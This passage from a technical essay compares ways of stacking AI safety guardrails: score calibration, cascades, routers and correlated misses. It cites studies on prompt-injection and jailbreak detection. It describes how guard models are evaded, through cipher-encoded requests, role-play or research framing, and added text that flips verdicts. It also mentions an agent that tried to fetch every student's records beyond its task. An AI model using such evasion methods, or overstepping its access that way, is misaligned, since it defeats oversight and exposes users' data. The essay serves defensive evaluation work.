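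False alarms also add up across a page. The harmless comments in the test came from web pages with 6.7 pieces of text on average, and the any-block stack flagged 2.5% of those pieces. Liu and colleagues estimate that the stack would reject 15.5% of harmless pages if one flag were enough to reject a page and the errors were independent.

### Combining scores

Counting flags discards information about how high each score was. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 each count as one flag. An orchestrator could instead compare the average score with a threshold, but this only works if a given score means the same thing for every guardrail.

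In the invented example below, guardrail A is calibrated, meaning its scores match the actual frequency of harm, so 80% of the messages it scores 0.8 are harmful. Guardrail B's scores are too high, and only 30% of the messages it scores 0.8 are harmful.

| | A's score | Harmful at that score | B's score | Harmful at that score | Average of raw scores | Average after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
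| Message 1 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.3 | 5% | 0.55 | 42.5% |
| Message 2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.8 | 30% | 0.60 | 35% |

The raw average ranks message 2 as the riskier one, because B's inflated 0.8 counts as much as A's. After calibration the order reverses.

To calibrate a guardrail, a developer runs it on labelled messages, groups them by score and calculates the share of each group that is harmful. The labelled messages need to resemble live traffic. Suppose half the messages in a test set are harmful, and 80% of the messages that score 0.8 are harmful. Harmful messages then get that score four times as often as harmless ones. In live traffic where one message in 100 is harmful, a message with the same score has only about a 4% chance of being harmful. If harmful examples are scarce, the developer can instead convert each score into the share of harmless messages that score at least as high. This puts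 the guardrails on a common scale and needs only harmless traffic.

Even an average of calibrated scores needs its own threshold. If two independent guardrails each estimate a 90% chance of harm, their combined evidence usually supports an estimate above 90%, but the average is still 90%.

Published tests suggest that developers shouldn't assume a guardrail is well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest error, at 0.0875, or about nine percentage points. WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard were among the most accurate classifiers tested, but their confidence was less reliable. A guardrail chosen for its accuracy could therefore still distort an average of several guardrails' scores.

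A guardrail may also provide more than one score. *Safety-Flag* (2026) takes two confidence scores from the same moderation model: the probability it assigns to its answer and a rating from 1 to 10 that it writes out. Some guardrails and adapters return only a flag, and *DARWIN* (2026) needed a different rule for each of six guard models just to extract a flag.

### Weights and vetoes

An orchestrator can also give some guardrails more weight than others. Suppose three guardrails have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the stack blocks when the combined weight of those that raise a flag is more than half the total. The first guardrail then decides every case alone. Developers therefore need to check the weights against the threshold to make sure the other guardrails can affect the decision.

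*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) combines weights with calibrated confidence to decide whether an AI agent may change a company's cloud infrastructure, for instance by deleting old backups. Several language models review each proposed change in roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Each approval adds the reviewer's weight multiplied by its confidence, and the change goes ahead only if the sum reaches a threshold, which is higher for riskier changes. The confidence figure draws on the reviewer's past accuracy instead of relying on the model's own estimate. For some changes, a confident rejection from a critical role is a veto.

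When a reviewer doesn't answer, a dangerous change is harder to approve because the system adds up approvals, but in a stack that adds up flags, a missing answer makes it easier for a dangerous message to get through.

He and Yu tested the system on 370 synthetic scenarios, running each five times. A single model reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a panel of copies of one model approved 21.0%. The full system approved 0.3% (about two of 600 trials) and wrongly rejected 3.1% of the safe changes. Without confidence weighting, unsafe approvals rose to 2.1% and wrong rejections to 5.8%. Without vetoes, unsafe approvals rose to 3.7%, but wrong rejections fell slightly. In a simulation where the reviewers' errors were fully correlated, the full system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

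I would treat the gap between 21.0% and 0.3% with caution. The panel of copies used a compact model, while the mixed panel could draw on two frontier models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from variety and how much from model quality. The scenarios also came from templates, and the researchers labelled them themselves.

Researchers had already tried learning from data how to combine verdicts. In 2024, NVIDIA's original Aegis project ran several guard models as an ensemble and adjusted the weight given to each model as feedback on its verdicts came in. R2-Guard, from the same year, fed scores for separate harm categories into a layer of logical rules, so evidence for one category could raise or lower the estimated probability that a message was unsafe overall.

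### Matching harm taxonomies

A developer may want different rules for different harms. The bank might block threats of violence when any one provider flags them, but only log insults. To apply such rules, the orchestrator must match each provider's categories to those of the others. Developers usually do this by writing a shared list of categories and assigning each provider's categories to it.

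In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) matched categories across nine safety datasets, which they merged into a benchmark called GuardZoo. For example, they matched "violence and physical harm" in one dataset with "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. This left 19 categories, which they reduced to 15 by merging those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

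Merging categories loses detail. If the shared list combines hate speech and discrimination, a developer who uses it can no longer apply a different rule to each, even if a provider's guardrail distinguishes them. Splitting a category is harder. If a provider has a single category for violence but the shared list has separate ones for threats and instructions, a developer can't tell from the provider's label alone where a flagged message belongs.

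Mo and colleagues found that mapping category names directly introduced errors, so they relabelled all 32,460 conversations. Three commercial models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, classified each conversation as safe or as violating one or more of the 15 categories. The models fully agreed on 20,133 conversations, and human annotators decided the other 12,327 (38%). All three models used the same list of categories, so a shared taxonomy doesn't guarantee that guardrails will apply it in the same way. Over a third of the unsafe conversations belonged in more than one category.

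Existing guard models performed poorly on the new list. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 70% of the test conversations as safe or unsafe, and its F1 score for naming the right categories was 13.8 out of 100. Training on GuardZoo raised these results to 88.2% and 70.4, respectively. A developer who combines guardrails without retraining them can therefore rely more on their safe-or-unsafe verdicts than on the categories they assign.

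Sometimes only one guardrail covers a category. Suppose the bank runs a personal-data detector, an injection classifier and OpenAI's moderation service, and a message contains an account number. Only the personal-data detector looks for account numbers. If the orchestrator records "safe" for the other two, a majority rule will never act on personal data, however good the detector is. The orchestrator should instead record "not covered" for them and count only the guardrails that check for that harm. The any-block rule avoids this problem, but only one guardrail still checks for personal data.

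Dropping an unmatched category from the shared list would remove even that check. Placing it under "other" keeps the flag, but the developer can't set a separate rule for it.

A guardrail may also flag some harms outside its taxonomy, which makes its coverage hard to judge. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on violations by AI agents. The model flagged 85% of a hand-picked set but only 54% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, with false-alarm rates of 9% and 10% respectively. According to the paper, this is because categories written for harmful content only partly apply to rules about what agents may do.

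### Cascades

In a cascade, a lightweight check runs first, and a more resource-intensive one runs only when needed. The outcome depends largely on the rule for when to run the second check. In this example, the two guardrails are independent, and each has the same 10% miss rate and 5% false-alarm rate as before.

Running the slower guardrail only on messages that the faster one has passed creates an any-block stack, in which either guardrail can block a message. This stack misses 1% of harmful messages and blocks 9.8% of harmless ones. *Guardrails* recommends running a pattern check and then Llama Guard for ordinary production use, and estimates that the pattern check takes under 10 milliseconds and Llama Guard takes one to three seconds. But the slower guardrail still runs on almost every message, because nearly all traffic is harmless and the faster check passes 95% of harmless messages.

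If the costly guardrail instead runs only on messages the cheap one has flagged, as in the LiteLLM pipelines described earlier, it checks about 5% of harmless messages. The stack then blocks a message only when both guardrails flag it, so false alarms fall to 0.25% and misses rise to 19%.

A compromise is to send only the doubtful cases to the costly check. With a scoring guardrail, the orchestrator might allow anything that scores below 0.1, block anything above 0.9 and pass on the rest. This works well if the cheap guardrail's errors mostly fall in the middle range. A confident error never reaches the second check, so poor calibration harms this design as much as it harms averaging. *Safety Reconstructed* therefore also counts the wrong verdicts that a guard model gives with over 90% confidence, and Qwen3Guard did substantially worse than LLaDA-Guard on that measure too.

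### Routers

A cascade tries guardrails in a fixed order, whereas a router chooses among them for each message. The router can choose by the kind of harm involved or by which guardrail is likely to be right.

RouteGuard, which Mo and colleagues built along with GuardZoo, chooses guard models by type of harm. Its five specialists cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. A separate router model lists the specialists each conversation needs, such as "agent, cyber", or returns an empty list if the conversation seems safe. Each chosen specialist identifies any violations in its own field, and the system reports all of them together, which applies the any-block rule among the specialists that run. If the list is empty, no specialist runs and the conversation counts as safe, so a harmful message that the router misclassifies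 as harmless gets no further check.

The researchers trained RouteGuard on 80% of the data from seven of the nine sources and tested it on the remainder. Its largest version judged 89.2% of conversations correctly as safe or unsafe, the same as the best single guard model trained on the same data. Its F1 score for categories was 72.2, against 71.8. The advantage was clearer on the two sources kept out of training, where RouteGuard scored 53.0 for categories, against 46.4 for the best single model tested. Accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe verdict was 87.1%, against 84.8%.

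Specialists helped most with unusual harms. On agent safety, the small specialist reached an F1 score of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general guard model of the same size. On non-violent misconduct, it did slightly worse than the general model. Routing quality also mattered. Overall accuracy fell to 71.3% when a simpler router chose among the same five specialists by looking up similar past conversations.

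RouteGuard's five specialists all started from the same small version of Qwen3Guard, so these results support specialisation but don't test a mix of providers. A developer could put guardrails from different providers behind a similar router, but would first have to reconcile their taxonomies, since RouteGuard's specialists all learned from a single one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed SCOUT, presented in *Send a SCOUT First*, to detect prompt injection with a mixed set of guardrails, including keyword rules, small classifiers and a GPT-4o judge. They first ran every detector on 400 labelled examples and recorded its verdicts and response times. SCOUT then handles each new message as follows.

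1. It finds the ten recorded examples whose attack structure is most similar to the message, ignoring the topic.

2. A language model with 4 billion parameters reads how each detector did on those examples. It predicts whether the detector will be right this time and how long it will take.

3. The cheap detectors that should be right run in parallel. SCOUT combines their verdicts in a weighted vote, with more weight for detectors that did well on similar examples.

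4. If the weighted agreement reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.875 for their main result, the vote stands. Otherwise SCOUT asks the GPT-4o judge, provided that it predicts the judge will be right. If it trusts none of the cheap detectors, it goes straight to the judge.

The main test set, SCOUT-450, has 255 attacks and 195 harmless messages, with extra examples of well-hidden attacks. The table gives the total running time for all 450 messages.

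| Method | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge on every message | 11.8% | 2.1% | 656 s |
| Majority vote, without the judge | 25.1% | 28.2% | 26 s |
| Cascade without predictions | 9.0% | 6.7% | 463 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 7.2% | 395 s |

Compared with the judge alone, SCOUT caught 14 more attacks, wrongly flagged 10 more harmless messages and took 40% less time. The majority vote did badly because most of the cheap detectors were weak. Weighting them by their overall reliability gave exactly the same error rates as the plain vote, so weighting helped only when the weights varied with the message.

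Much of SCOUT's improvement over the judge comes from the cascade. Adding the predictions caught seven more attacks and raised one more false alarm, but the test set is too small for that difference to mean much. The predictions also saved 68 seconds compared with the plain cascade. When Zhang and colleagues added two more detectors to the pool, the false-alarm rate fell to 5.1%, but the miss rate rose to 10.2%.

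The researchers also tested SCOUT, without retraining, on three other collections of 1,000 messages each, using either GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 as the judge. SCOUT was faster than the judge alone in all six comparisons and missed fewer attacks in five. In the sixth, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks and the judge missed 0.8%, but SCOUT flagged 17.4% of the harmless messages, compared with the judge's 37.4%. All the tests were in English, and none included an attacker who tried to fool the router.

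### More outcomes than allow and block

A payment by the bank's agent may look suspicious without being clearly fraudulent. Blocking it could annoy an honest customer, and allowing it could empty the account. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), developed at Oracle, adds two outcomes between blocking and allowing. "Confirm" pauses the action until the user approves it. "Reflect" lets the event through but gives the agent feedback so it can correct course.

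Each check reports whether it found a violation and why, and the developer's settings assign an outcome to each kind of violation. If the outcomes differ, the most restrictive one applies, in the order block, confirm, reflect, allow. This extends the any-block rule to four outcomes. For the suspicious payment, an injection check might lead to "reflect" and a check for unrequested actions to "confirm", so the agent would have to ask the customer. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent with a quiz task for one student tried to obtain every student's records. The checks inside the agent allowed the request, but a check against the agent's written role blocked it, and the block took precedence.

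Kachuee and colleagues ran MAS-Guard on six benchmarks of attacks on agents. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent's model, 27.1% of attacks succeeded without guardrails and 4.8% with them, and performance on harmless tasks stayed within the limit the researchers had set. With two other agent models, MAS-Guard cut the success rate by 86.3% and 71.5%. The checks inside the agent accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the rate to 7.8% by themselves. Adding checks of message content against each agent's role lowered it to 5.1%.

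Every check that required a language model used Google's Gemma 4, so this system also combines roles rather than providers. The researchers measured the effect of removing groups of checks, but they didn't compare the four outcomes with a simple choice between allow and block. It is therefore unclear how much "confirm" and "reflect" contribute.

Under this ordering, one overcautious check set to "block" overrides any number of milder verdicts, so a developer who wants customers to decide doubtful cases has to reserve "block" for violations that the check identifies reliably. A "confirm" verdict also requires a person to answer it. If the bank's agent pays invoices overnight, the developer has to decide whether to treat an unanswered request as a refusal or hold it until morning.

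## Why might several providers do better than one?

Each extra guardrail adds delay, expense and false alarms, so a developer needs a reason to use more than one. There are five main arguments for combining guardrails from several providers. Some are reasons to run several at once, while others are only reasons to keep the option of switching providers.

### The arguments for pooling

Providers cover different harms and languages. Google built its guard model ShieldGemma to detect four kinds of harm (sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment), according to *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla.ai's catalogue page *DuoGuard* describes a small classifier that scores text in 12 categories, including jailbreak prompts. Differences between languages can be even larger. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) compared guard models on one set of prompts in many languages.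 WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, had an F1 score of 93.9 out of 100 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard, from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic. Wang and Li make a competing guardrail, but neither of these models is theirs.

Providers also train on different data, and a guard model tends to recognise what resembles its training examples. Wu and colleagues list training sets ranging from 10,500 examples for ShieldGemma to 2.8 million for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard. Providers' data can overlap, though, and so can their base models. Meta and Google both used HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. Of the 18 guard models on the list, eight build on Alibaba's Qwen models and six on Meta's Llama models, including some made by other organisations.

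The third argument is that a developer who isn't tied to one provider can replace a weak or withdrawn guardrail without rewriting the application. Guardrails do get withdrawn, as LLM Guard and Perspective show, and a new version can be worse than the old one. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested successive versions of Llama Guard on categories of harm from Instagram's rules. The average F1 score rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and the fourth. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found a much larger decline in Protect AI's injection detector. In one test, the first version flagged 3.5% of harmless tool results and the second flagged 30.1%.

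A developer needs a common interface, such as any-guardrail's, to replace a guardrail, but doesn't need a second guardrail already running. A second guardrail mainly helps until the replacement is ready. The replacement will need its own threshold, so switching takes some testing even if the application code stays the same.

Outsiders can inspect and test open components, which is an advantage. Young (2025) tested ten downloadable guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, but left out commercial services because their terms restrict this kind of testing. Two of the ten, one from NVIDIA and one from IBM, sometimes stopped classifying and wrote harmful content themselves, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Openness has limits, since only two of the 15 detectors that Liu tested came with enough published information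 to check what they had been trained on. The argument for open guardrails applies just as well to a developer who uses only one.

The last argument is that a company that supplies the filter for its own language model is judging its own product, and has a commercial reason to keep refusals rare. The filter might also share the model's blind spots. Wu and colleagues scored guard models separately on answers from Qwen and Gemma models, which allows a rough check of this second worry. Google's larger ShieldGemma scored 62.0 on the Qwen answers and only 51.2 on those from Google's own Gemma. But Meta's Llama Guard 2 also dropped, from 66.6 to 58.1, although Meta made neither of the models that wrote the answers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 83.7 on answers from Alibaba's own Qwen models and 83.6 on those from Gemma. These figures don't show any consistent blindness to a company's own models, so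 the argument rests mainly on incentives.

### How the ranking changes between domains

The coverage argument is the easiest to test. Kang and colleagues built their benchmark, Poly-Guard, from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, such as finance, law and social media. They extracted over 1,000 rules and had language models with little safety training write messages that broke each rule. They then had each message rewritten to keep the topic but obey the rule. A guardrail that reacts only to alarming words would flag both versions.

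They ran 19 guardrails on the result. The table shows the F1 score of the best guardrail in selected domains, next to the scores of two guard models from IBM and Meta. MDJudge comes from the research group OpenSafetyLab, and the entry called LLM Guard used GPT-4o to judge the text.

| Domain | Best guardrail | Its score | Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | Llama Guard 4 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, streaming | LLM Guard with GPT-4o | 79.2 | 71.9 | 64.7 |
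| EU AI Act | Granite Guardian 3B | 67.9 | 67.9 | 5.3 |
| EU data protection law | MDJudge 2 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 6.0 |
| Human resources, service companies | Granite Guardian 5B | 84.6 | 80.1 | 36.3 |
| Finance | Granite Guardian 3B | 90.4 | 90.4 | 58.5 |
| Law | Granite Guardian 3B | 80.2 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| Computer code | Granite Guardian 5B | 64.0 | 63.8 | 39.0 |
| Cybersecurity | MDJudge 2 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 83.5 |

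The best guardrail differs by domain, and one that does well in one domain can be nearly useless in another. Llama Guard 4 does well on cybersecurity, but a company that tested it only there would not learn how it handles requests that break the EU AI Act. The lowest scores partly reflect what the providers set out to detect. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero on finance, but Microsoft designed it to detect things like hate and violence, which a polite request for help with insider trading does not contain.

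The same table also weakens the case for pooling. Kang and colleagues split the eight domains into 12 columns of results. Granite Guardian 3B averaged 76.5 over the 12 and was never more than 7.3 points behind the leader. A developer who used a router to send every message to the best guardrail for its column would have averaged 79.3, a gain of under three points. Even that gain assumes a perfect router and guardrails chosen after seeing the test results.

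The guardrails differed more under attack. The researchers took harmful examples that five of the strongest guardrails had all flagged, and added text designed to change their verdicts. This worked 92.8% of the time on the 5-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian and 19.8% of the time on WildGuard, which hadn't led in any domain. A developer who chose by F1 score alone would not have picked WildGuard, even though it withstood these attacks best.

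Language models wrote the test messages, based mostly on Western policies, and some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company. I would therefore give more weight to the size of the gaps than to the exact order.

### Missing harm and blocking too much

F1 scores don't show whether a guardrail's errors come from missing unsafe content or flagging safe content. Wu and colleagues looked at both kinds of error in TRACE, which has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Four language models answered the prompts, and the researchers kept 5,000 sets of prompt, answer and reasoning trace (the working-out that some models write before they answer). Three larger models labelled each part as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people settled cases where those models could not point to a passage supporting the label.

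The 18 guard models differed widely in their error rates. Llama Guard 2 and both sizes of ShieldGemma had much higher false-alarm rates than miss rates. Six others had the opposite pattern and let through a lot of harmful content: Llama Guard 1, the larger Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. A few had a better balance. On prompts, the larger PolyGuard (which has no connection with the Poly-Guard benchmark) missed 9.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones. The larger YuFeng-XGuard did best on answers, missing 10.6% of the harmful ones and flagging 14.8% of the harmless ones.

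Combining a guardrail that blocks too much with one that misses too much does not cancel out their faults. The stack keeps every false alarm of the first under the any-block rule, and every miss of the second under the all-must-flag rule. If a guardrail's only fault is that it blocks too much or too little, and it returns a score, the developer can correct that by moving its threshold, which takes much less work than adding a second guardrail.

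Whether a guardrail tends to block too much or too little also varies between studies. ShieldGemma blocked too much in TRACE, but in Young's tests the larger version passed 95.9% of harmless prompts and caught only 32.2% of harmful ones. The two studies used different test prompts and gave the model different instructions, so a developer can't assume that a tendency reported in one study will appear in a new application.

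TRACE contains some evidence that guardrails have different strengths that no choice of threshold would explain. Some of its attacks hide a request in a code, such as a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. PolyGuard had the best overall score on prompts, 91.2, but scored 4.6 on the encoded ones. The larger Llama Guard 3 model scored 73.1 overall but 55.0 on the encoded prompts. That is still a poor score, but a developer worried about such attacks would get more from Llama Guard 3 despite its lower overall score.

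Language made less difference in TRACE than in Wang and Li's comparison. The same guard models led in both English and Chinese for prompts, answers and reasoning traces. These results give a bank that serves customers in both languages no reason to buy a separate guardrail for each.

### Can a buyer simply pick the best one?

If one guardrail reliably outperformed the rest, a developer could use it alone. Young's study suggests that published rankings are a poor guide to which guardrail that is. Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, and Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% on the 145 prompts written for the study.

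Four of the other models did better than Qwen3Guard on the new prompts. The smallest Llama Guard 3 came first with 51.0%, although its overall accuracy was only 59.9%. Because there were so few new prompts, each score on them has a margin of error of about eight points, so the order among the top models is uncertain.

Qwen3Guard's makers may have trained it on the public prompts or similar ones, which could explain the drop. Young raises this possibility but can't prove it. The new prompts were also a different kind of test, because many present a request as research or ordinary business. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the vendor database. An honest supplier might send the same message, so part of the drop may come from disagreement about what a guardrail should block.

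The gaps Young reports for the other models also need careful reading, because the public part of the test included about 500 harmless conversations and the new part had only ten harmless prompts. The larger Llama Guard 3 scored 51.1% on the public part and 24.8% on the new part, but this drop came mostly from having fewer harmless prompts to get right. It caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts in the whole test, so it did about as badly on the familiar attacks as on the new ones. The mix of prompts doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop in the same way, since that model caught 82.0% of harmful prompts overall.

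In October 2026, Liu studied the same question for prompt injection and explained the answer more fully. The study covers 15 detectors and three tests. AgentDojo simulates an agent that works with things like bank accounts and calendars, and τ-bench simulates a customer service agent. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. In each test, Liu set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then measured how many injections it caught. The table shows the results for six of the detectors.

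| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the full rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With 15 detectors, none of these values is significantly different from zero. Rankings by false alarms were more stable, with a value of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

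A maker's own figures can differ greatly from these results. In Meta's private test, PromptGuard 2 missed 2.5% of attacks at the same 1% false-alarm rate, but in Liu's tests it missed between 31% and 90%. Meta tested it on jailbreaks typed as prompts, whereas Liu's attacks were in tool results and documents.

Training data accounts for much of the pattern, at least for the two detectors that Liu could audit. PIGuard's training set contains 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. None of their attacks appear in the half of BIPIA that Liu used for the main results, but both halves have the same style and sit in the same kinds of document. The training set also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. This didn't help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with those instructions and 55.8% of the cases with the other nine. Horizon-Labs's training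 data didn't overlap with any of the tests, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool results, and Horizon-Labs came first on both agent tests.

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard was effective against injections hidden in data. If a developer had relied on that conclusion to protect an agent like AgentDojo's, PIGuard would have caught about one attack in 50 at this threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches more attacks but also flags 29.5% of harmless tool results, including a message confirming a new password.

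A developer can still pick a good guardrail. Horizon-Labs would have been a sound choice for either simulated agent, and a developer could have found that out by testing on the agent's own tool results. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison done in partnership with NVIDIA, concludes that no single guardrail is best because products differ in which errors they can tolerate. This is a reason to choose carefully, but not necessarily to use more than one guardrail.

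Liu's breakdown of BIPIA by type of attack gives the stronger support for combining detectors. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions that changed how the model answered the user's own request, but only 16% of one group of attacks on code. A small general model acting as a judge caught 61% of that group, but only 1% of the instructions that Sheltron mostly caught. A developer who expects both kinds of attack would want both detectors. When the hidden text asked for some unrelated, harmless task, PIGuard caught 93% of the attacks, the next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

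### The case for one configurable guardrail

Someone could accept all these differences and still think a developer should use one capable guard model instead of a stack, with one policy to write and one threshold to adjust.

A stack of three guardrails is harder to manage than one. It has three thresholds, three harm taxonomies and a rule for combining the verdicts, and changing any of them can alter the error rates of the whole. When a customer asks why the bank blocked a message, staff have to work out which guardrail flagged it and under which provider's policy. In Help Net Security's *OpenGuardrails*, Peter Albert, the head of information security at InfluxData, advises companies that adopt an open-source guardrail to run regular checks and commission an independent audit at least once a year. A company with three guardrails would have to do this for each one and then test the combination.

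The deeper objection is that many differences between guardrails come from policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) points out that a plain "safe" or "unsafe" label can mean different things under different safety policies. Qwen3Guard therefore has a middle label, "controversial", which a developer can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). In Wang and Li's results, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat dataset, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis dataset. Both modes use the same weights, but someone who saw only the scores might take the two modes for two products with different strengths.

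If guardrails disagree because their makers chose to prohibit different things, combining them doesn't correct anyone's mistakes. Under the any-block rule, the application blocks everything that any provider prohibits, which is a policy that nobody chose. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. A bank using this model could rewrite the policy, because the policy is part of each request, but it couldn't do so with a hosted service whose policy is fixed.

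OpenGuardrails puts the single-guardrail approach into practice. One model checks for both harmful content and attempts to manipulate the language model, and each request can carry its own list of forbidden categories and its own threshold. A bank could forbid political content in its public chatbot and allow it in a tool for its analysts, with the same model behind both. Like Llama Guard, OpenGuardrails takes its score from the first word of its verdict. If z_safe and z_unsafe are the model's raw scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", the probability of harm is

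p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)),

and the guardrail flags the text if p is at least as high as the threshold. For example, if the raw score for "unsafe" is one point higher, p is 0.73. The guardrail would flag that message at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

Wang and Li report that their own product had average F1 scores of 87.1 on English prompts (the best rival average was 85.1), 88.5 on English answers (80.5) and 97.3 on prompts in many languages (85.0). The developers compressed the model from a 14-billion-parameter original, and it returned 95% of its verdicts within 274.6 milliseconds. If these figures hold up, one guardrail can do better on average than any of its rivals, in more languages, with a delay that few users would notice.

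The averages make OpenGuardrails' lead look more uniform than it is. It came first on only two of the six sets of English prompts. On English answers, much of its lead came from one dataset, on which it scored 95.4 and the best rival 70.5. Without that dataset, its average would be 86.1, against 84.1 for the best rival. Given Young's and Liu's findings, a buyer should look for the same results on material that the developers have never handled. Wang and Li acknowledge that targeted attacks may still fool the model and that it needs extra training for some regions, which their company sells. OpenGuardrails also uses a separate component to find and mask personal data, so it isn't quite a single guardrail.

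Larger companies have taken the same approach. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter classifier that takes a policy written in plain language and classifies both text and images. Mistral says it outperforms models up to seven times its size and runs on one 16-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it classified the text correctly under all of them. The model outperformed the general-purpose GPT-5 model on this test, by OpenAI's own measurements.

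Configurability solves the problem of mismatched policies, but it can't give a guard model an ability it lacks. Adding "encoded requests" to the list of forbidden content won't enable a model to decode a cipher. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either if harmful texts score no higher than harmless ones. On AgentDojo, PIGuard either caught 2.1% of the attacks or raised a great many false alarms, depending on the threshold. Relying on a single guardrail also makes attacks easier to reuse, because wording that gets past it will work on every application that has no other guardrail.

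A developer could combine the two approaches by giving two configurable guard models from different makers the same written policy. Most of their remaining disagreements would come from differences in what each can detect, and this kind of difference makes a second guardrail useful.

### Different strengths and shared misses

The studies show that guardrails differ in how well they handle particular domains, languages and types of attack, and in their balance of errors. A second guardrail can help only if it differs from the first, so combining them could work. But none of these comparisons measures how much combining them would help, because they mostly report each guardrail's results separately.

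If one guardrail misses 10 of 100 harmful messages and another misses 30, a system that blocks a message when either guardrail flags it could miss anywhere from 0 to 10. The separate miss rates don't show how many messages both guardrails miss, or whether their misses are independent.

Sheltron and the judge complement each other because each catches a kind of attack that the other mostly misses, but two detectors that each catch half of the same kind might catch the same half. Young's results give a reason to expect some overlap. At least seven of the ten guard models failed on each of 291 prompts, about a fifth of the test, and most of these were role-play jailbreaks or requests presented as research. The best of the ten models caught only a quarter of the attacks framed as ordinary business.

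## Do guardrails from different providers fail on different inputs?

Stacking guardrails is usually justified by multiplying their miss rates. If two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful messages, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, should get past both. The earlier figures for the any-block rule relied on this argument, which holds only if the guardrails err independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests the argument on checks for AI agents.

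For two guardrails that examine the same messages, an exact formula does without the assumption of independence. If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the error correlation, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second corrects for shared errors. When both guardrails miss 10%, the square root equals 0.09. The joint miss rate is then 1% at φ = 0, about 4.9% (0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09) at φ = 0.43, and 10% at φ = 1. At φ = 0.43, the second guardrail therefore stops about half of what the first one missed, compared with nine tenths if their errors were independent.

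A second guardrail can be useless even when φ is moderate, if the two miss rates differ. Suppose one guardrail misses 10% and the other misses 30%. Their errors can't be identical, so φ can't exceed about 0.51. At that value, every message that the better guardrail misses also gets past the weaker one, so the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

Correlation between guardrails reduces false alarms under the any-block rule, because two guardrails that flag the same harmless messages block fewer in total than two that flag different ones.

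### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models, when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail at different times. As Yang recounts, Knight and Leveson (1986) found in an experiment that the versions did not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown that independence could fail even if the teams had nothing in common, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

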